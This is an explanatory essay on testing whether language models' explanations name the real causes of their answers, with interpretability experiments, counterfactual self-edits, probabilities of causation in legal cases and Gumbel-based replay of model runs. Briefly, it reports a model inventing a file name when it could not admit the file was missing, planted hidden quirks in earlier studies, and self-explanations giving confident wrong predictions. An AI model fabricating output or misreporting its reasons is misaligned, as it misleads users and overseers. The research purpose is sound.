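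One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead. Another model invented a file name because its instructions required a reply with "NO other text", which prevented it from saying that the file was missing.

#### Reading the model's activity did not help

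Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to test three tools that interpret a model's internal activity. They turned each investigation into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It worked unaided or with up to five uses of one tool.

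None of the three tools improved the predictions. The first answers questions about a stretch of activity in plain language. The second describes the activity at chosen points in the text. The third lists which sparse features, like those in the previous section, are most active at those points.

The measure was the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. In a series of checks on Gemma, the tools changed this chance by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Predictors based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result.

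The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk tends to appear in the model's activity as something absent from the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the hard part is connecting it to the result. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit had worked.

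The study only allowed the predictor to read the activity, so the result does not count against feature interventions. The study also covered a selected set of behaviours. It started with 4,433 claims about Gemma and kept 1,294 after filtering for concrete causes, reproducible effects and edits that changed only one thing, and after balancing true and false claims.

#### Training models to predict themselves

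Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B, on claims about their own behaviour. Each model received one of its own exchanges and had to answer, yes or no, whether a particular edit would have changed what it did.

Both models improved substantially, including on exchanges from a different source, in which an automated tester put models through difficult scenarios. They also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. The improvement generalised more widely than Hase and Potts found between their two settings. On the held-out investigations, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had read the same exchanges as an outsider.

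Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to a hint rose from 59 to 68 percent, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviour, the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. They helped weak observers, who make fewer correct guesses on their own, but misled strong ones, who may abandon a correct guess after reading a wrong prediction.

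If a model had special access to its own workings, it should learn to predict itself better than another model trained on the same evidence would. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. The training seems to have taught them how a particular model generally behaves, but not what happened in any one case.

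### Models that write their own altered cases

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tests counterfactuals that a model writes itself. The model first classifies a text, then makes a small edit intended to change its answer. The researchers give it the edited text and see whether the answer changes. For a bail file, the model might replace "no fixed address" with the address of a flat and leave the rest alone. Its explanation is then a prediction that anyone can check by running the model again.

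The study used ten models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, all from older families (Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models succeeded much more often at making edits that changed the answer, and the share of such edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also concentrated their edits on the words that people had marked as evidence.

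Asking models to identify their main reason before editing made their edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, but the edits changed the answer less often. A lawyer who reviewed only the edits would have preferred these, even though they were less accurate. The request apparently led the models to select words that a reader would consider good evidence, which were not always the words their own answers depended on.

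An edit that changes the verdict is weak evidence of why the model reached the original one. If a model changes a bail file to say that the prosecution has dropped the charges, it will almost certainly release the defendant, whatever led it to refuse bail before. Small edits make this problem less likely but do not rule it out, since a single word can turn a damning review into a favourable one. The model can make that edit using general information about favourable reviews, even if it cannot identify why it called the original unfavourable.

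### When a good prediction has another source

An explanation can also help an observer without naming the cause of the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small models questions about passages from Wikipedia. An observer model had to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, and the researchers measured how much various explanations of the first answer helped. These are the gains for Llama 3 8B in the share of answers predicted exactly:

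| What the observer saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 16.9 |
| The word or phrase that most influenced the answer | −0.3 |

Reasoning written in advance was by far the most useful. But Hong and Roth also got an average gain of 18.2 points when they used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Since Llama's reasoning cannot describe what caused another model's answer, most of its value probably came from the information it contained about the passage.

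In one of their examples, an observer had to predict how a model would answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The observer first guessed a date. After reading the model's earlier reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the observer correctly predicted that the model would say there was no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have given the observer the same help.

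Suppose a model deciding bail refuses defendants who have missed court dates, but always cites their lack of an address. If nearly everyone without an address has also missed court dates, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most of the verdicts correctly, even though the missed dates are the real cause. The observer would be wrong about a defendant who has no address but has never missed a court date, so the result of the test depends on whether the altered cases include such a defendant.

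A correct explanation can also fail the test. Suppose the missing address was an operative reason for the model's refusal, but the file also contained a threat to a witness that would have been enough for a refusal by itself. An observer who reads only about the address will wrongly predict that the defendant would have been released if they had had a flat. An explanation that mentioned both grounds would have led to a better prediction, even if the threat was only a backup reason.

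Researchers can narrow the possibilities by choosing altered cases for which rival explanations predict different verdicts. They would need files with only the address and files with only the missed dates to separate the effects of the two. They can also test whether an explanation contains anything specific to the model that wrote it by checking, as Hong and Roth did, whether it predicts that model better than it predicts others. Llama's reasoning predicted Llama better than it predicted other models by about 6 points.

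## From an average effect to a single verdict

Suppose that, in an experiment, judges refuse bail in 60 percent of cases when the file lists no address and in 30 percent when the same file lists one. A defendant with no address on file has just been refused bail and wants to know whether he would have been granted it if his file had listed one. He can't learn this from the experiment, because his judge decided the case only once, without an address on file, and nobody can observe what the verdict would have been with one.

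Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the gap between an average effect and a single case with Ann, who has a headache. In a large randomised trial, 30 percent of people recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. If Ann is deciding whether to take one, those two figures are all she needs. If she has already taken it and her headache has gone, the only uncertainty is whether she would have recovered anyway. Most research is about what a treatment will do, while courts usually ask what caused something that has already happened.

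### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, one of the two computer scientists behind the Halpern-Pearl test, defined a quantity for the question Ann asks afterwards. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the verdict would have been different without a factor, given that the factor was present and the judge did reach that verdict. For a refusal of bail, with 0 standing for release,

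PN = P(*Y*(address) = 0 | no address, bail refused).

Suppose judges refuse bail to 60 of 100 defendants who have no address, and would have refused it to 30 if all 100 had had one. Even if those 30 were all among the original 60, the other 30 of the 60 would have gone home. So at least half of the refusals depended on the missing address.

The true share could be higher, because the 30 defendants refused bail with an address might not be among the 60 refused without one. Perhaps each of the 30 would have lived next door to a witness, so a judge would refuse them bail only if they had the address. Then all 60 of the others would have gone home if they had had an address, and the probability of necessity would be 1. Both descriptions produce refusal rates of 60 and 30 percent, so we can't determine which is right from any amount of data on the two rates.

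Sometimes the rates also set an upper limit. If judges refuse 95 of 100 defendants without an address and would refuse 60 of the same 100 with one, only 40 would go home with an address. At most 40 of the 95 refusals, or 42 percent, can then have depended on it, and at least 35 of the 95 (37 percent) did. Writing *p*₁ for the rate of the verdict when the factor is present and *p*₀ for the rate when it is absent,

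max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that narrowing these limits requires further assumptions. The formula already assumes that the presence of the factor is unrelated to how the case would otherwise turn out, which random assignment achieves.

A common further assumption is monotonicity, which here means that having an address never causes a refusal. Under this assumption, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit. But Dawid and colleagues consider the assumption strong, and data cannot confirm it because it concerns both potential outcomes of the same person.

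They prefer to collect evidence about the process. In a version of the aspirin example with the same recovery rates, they suppose that the drug works only through one intermediate effect, and that we know how often it produces that effect and how often recovery follows. The upper limit falls from 1 to 0.76, while the lower limit stays at 0.6. If the stated reason is a precedent, the intermediate step might be the judge's acceptance of its reading of the law. Judges in an experiment could record whether they accept that reading before giving their verdicts.

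### Six reversals by Chinese judges

In the experiment with the general's appeal, 6 of the 10 Chinese judges who read the strong precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 3 of the 21 who read *Šainović*. The rates are 0.60 and 0.14, so the probability that a reversal depended on the strong precedent is at least

(0.60 − 0.14)/0.60 ≈ 0.77,

or 0.76 if we use the exact counts. Put differently, ten judges with *Šainović* would have produced about 1.4 reversals, so at least 4.6 of the six reversals needed the other precedent. The upper limit is 1.

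The lower limit is very uncertain because the groups are so small. The reversal rate was 4.2 times as high with the strong precedent, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 13.4, which puts the lower limit between 0.24 and 0.93. Liu and colleagues had assigned only a fifth of the judges to the strong precedent because they expected those judges' verdicts to vary less, and later called this a mistake. They consider such a large effect plausible, since they had expected nearly every verdict to change. The pooled results from seven countries suggest a much smaller effect. If 20 percent of judges reverse with *Šainović* and 26 percent with the strong precedent, the lower limit is only 0.23.

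Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, describe the result of such a calculation as an uncertain interval within which a probability must lie. They add that the choice of comparison can be a matter of policy as well as science. Tobacco companies facing claims for the cost of treating smokers could argue that smokers save health services money by dying early. Courts have usually refused to consider this argument, and instead compare the real world with one where people live just as long but in better health.

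The choice of comparison matters for the Chinese judges too. The figure of 0.77 concerns what they would have done if they had read *Šainović*, a ruling for the other side, instead of the strong precedent. If we compare the strong precedent with *Vasiljević* instead, the lower limit is 0.71, because 3 of the 17 judges who read *Vasiljević* still reversed. Every judge had some precedent, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with none. The calculation also does not use the judges' written reasons, so it gives the same figure for the one judge who reversed and mentioned the strong precedent as for the five who reversed without mentioning it.

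### Why courts look for a doubled rate

If a factor doubles the rate of an outcome, at least half of the outcomes that occur with the factor would not have occurred without it. Above a doubling, the factor was more likely than not necessary, which is the usual standard of proof in civil cases. With RR for the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, the lower limit is

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR,

and this exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 American ruling, *Cook v. United States*, that applied this rule to people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination.

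The rule can help to prove causation but not to disprove it. If judges refuse bail in 45 percent of cases without an address and 30 percent with one, the ratio is only 1.5, but the probability of necessity can be anything from 0.33 to 1. A ratio below 2 is therefore not enough for an employer who has to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. The employer needs an upper limit below one half on the probability of necessity, as in the example with refusal rates of 95 and 60 percent.

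An overall doubling can also hide large differences between people. Dawid and colleagues imagine a treatment with recovery rates of 36 percent for those who take it and 18 percent for those who do not. The population consists of two groups of equal size:

| | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without | Lower limit on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 18% | 0.50 |
| Group A | 60% | 12% | 0.80 |
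| Group B | 12% | 24% | 0 |

For someone in group B who took the treatment and recovered, the overall figure of 0.50 is badly misleading, because the treatment halves the recovery rate in that group. If we know the rates for each group but not which group the person is in, the lower limit is 0.67, because most people who recover after treatment come from group A. A bail study might similarly combine judges who care a lot about addresses with others who are lenient towards homeless defendants.

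Applying a group's figure to one person also requires that the person resemble the people in the study, including in how they came to have the factor. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* equates the share of cases due to an exposure with the probability that it caused an individual's case, on the condition that the individual is randomly selected from the group. Litigants are not randomly selected, and the factors in their cases are rarely random either. A lawyer might cite a bold precedent only before a judge who seems receptive, and that judge might have ruled the same way without it.

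Tian and Pearl show how far this can change the answer, using invented data on a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned to take the drug die, as do 14 of 1,000 assigned to go without it. The ratio is barely above 1, so the usual formula gives a lower limit of 0.125 for the probability of necessity. Another 2,000 patients chose for themselves. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who did not, 28 died. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the 28 deaths among those who did not take it account for all of them. So both of the patients who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. A comparable study of judges would need both verdicts from an experiment in which the precedent was withheld and records of real cases in which lawyers chose whether to cite it.

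Courts differ over whether group figures can settle an individual case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of a black man in Georgia who relied on a statewide study of race and capital sentencing. It held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that he had offered no evidence specific to that case. William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that in cases about as serious as McCleskey's, 34 percent of defendants received a death sentence when the victim was white, as McCleskey's was, and 14 percent when the victim was black. He concluded that almost 59 percent of the defendants sentenced to death in the white-victim cases would have received a lesser sentence if the victims had been black. That figure, (34 − 14)/34, is the lower limit for this share if the cases were otherwise comparable.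 But it averages over many juries and prosecutors, and those in McCleskey's case may have been unusual in either direction.

South Korea's Supreme Court took a similar view of smoking and lung cancer, holding that a statistical link does not establish the cause of an individual's disease when other risk factors may be present. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, objects that the court confused proving that something is probable with proving that it is certain. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, about one in 20 smokers who have it would have had it without smoking. The probability that smoking was necessary for a typical smoker's lung cancer is therefore at least 95 percent.

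Broadbent adds that smoking may also have caused cancer in the one person who would have had it anyway, so the probability that smoking was a cause may be even higher. The probability of necessity can likewise understate how often a reason was operative when verdicts are overdetermined. It can also overstate how often a reason was operative when a factor was necessary for the verdict without being a reason for it.

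### A model can decide the same case again

A study of judges uses other judges and defendants as substitutes for the ones in the litigant's case. A researcher with access to a language model can give it the litigant's own file as often as necessary, so the researcher doesn't need to ask whether the file is typical.

If the software always picks the most probable next piece of text and repeats its calculations exactly, the model gives the same verdict every time for the same input. One run with the address and one without then show both potential outcomes, and so whether removing the address changed the verdict. Nobody can make this comparison for a judge. But the result holds only for that setting, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, note evidence that models perform worse when forced to answer this way. The comparison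 also hides the size of the effect, a weakness Siegel and colleagues found in the insertion test.

When the software picks at random according to the model's probabilities, repeated runs show only how far those probabilities shift. In the CHIVE investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses with the original input names and in 1 of 30 with neutral ones. By the formula, the probability that one of the errors depended on the names is at least 25/26, or 0.96. Even allowing for chance in samples of 30, the lower limit is probably above 0.7. This edit was the most informative of those the investigator tried, so these results may somewhat overstate its effect, but new runs would be an easy way to check.

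### The same run without the reason

Running the edited prompt once is not enough to learn about one particular response among the 26, because the new run also involves new random choices. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". When they give the model its own answer up to the word "blue" and let it continue, the rest comes out different, although they have changed nothing. If they had replaced "blue" with "purple", they could not have told which differences came from the new colour and which from chance.

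Their solution is to record the randomness and reuse it. The software adds a random number to the logarithm of the probability of each possible next piece of text, then picks the piece with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each piece with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Reusing only the random number generator's seed is not enough, because an edit that changes the length of the text can change which random numbers go with which words.

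Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.8 for refusing bail and 0.2 for release, and that supplying an address changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. In one run, the random numbers are 0.3 for refusal and 1.0 for release:

| File | Total for refusal | Total for release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address | ln 0.8 + 0.3 ≈ 0.08 | ln 0.2 + 1.0 ≈ −0.61 | Refuse |
| Address | ln 0.4 + 0.3 ≈ −0.62 | ln 0.6 + 1.0 ≈ 0.49 | Release |

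The missing address made the difference in this run. With random numbers of 1.5 and 0.5, the model would have refused bail on both files. Over many runs, half of the original refusals would become releases.

That answer depends on how the software picks an option. It could draw one random number between 0 and 1 and always list the likeliest option first. On the original file, it would then refuse bail if the number is below 0.8. On the edited file, release is likelier and comes first, so it would release the defendant if the number is below 0.6. Three quarters of the original refusals would become releases, although each file has the same probabilities as before. For these rates, the general formula limits that share to between 0.5 and 0.75, and the two methods of picking give the two limits.

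Chatzi and colleagues favour the Gumbel method because it keeps the original choice unless the edit makes some alternative relatively more likely. This is a sensible convention for generating comparisons. But if a deployed system used another method, replaying Gumbel numbers would not show what that system would have done. A researcher needs the system's own method and the random numbers it drew to find that out.

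If nobody saved the numbers, researchers can try to infer them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) works out which Gumbel numbers could have produced an existing text, then uses them to generate what an altered model would have written. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so this yields a range of alternatives. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) edits the prompt instead, to produce versions of a student's writing that should receive a different score. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the recorded randomness keeps the new version close to the original. The setting is useful for making practice material, but a court would have no obvious way to choose it.

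Replaying is also harder when a model reasons at length before its verdict. If the edited run contains an extra sentence early on, the random number that originally helped pick the verdict may now help pick a word in the middle of the reasoning. For most purposes, the shift from 80 to 40 percent is more informative than the outcome of one run, because it describes how the model treats this file rather than which random numbers were drawn.

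### What more runs cannot settle

More runs do not solve overdetermination. If a model refuses bail in all 30 runs with the address and all 30 without it, another thousand runs would make us more certain that the address was not necessary, but would not show whether it was operative.

More runs also cannot separate the effects of different changes within one edit. Changing "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" replaces two names at once, and 30 responses cannot show whether replacing just one would have been enough to cause the error. Even an edit that changes only one thing may reveal little about the model's reasons. Karvonen and colleagues excluded unstable behaviour from their test set, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Enough runs would establish that the rewording mattered, but not that the model was responding to anything a reader would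 recognise as a reason.

Finally, the model that gave the verdict may no longer exist. Suppose a court office used a commercial model in March to recommend refusing bail, and the provider has since updated it. Running the file in December tests the new version, which may treat it differently. To repeat the original test, a researcher would need the old version, the complete input (including any hidden instructions and attached documents) and the sampling settings. To replay the exact run, they would also need the random numbers. Anyone can keep a copy of an openly available model such as Gemma, but access to an old version of a commercial model usually depends on the provider. Without a copy, the defendant has to draw conclusions from the behaviour of a similar model, much as a study of judges relies on the verdicts of other judges.
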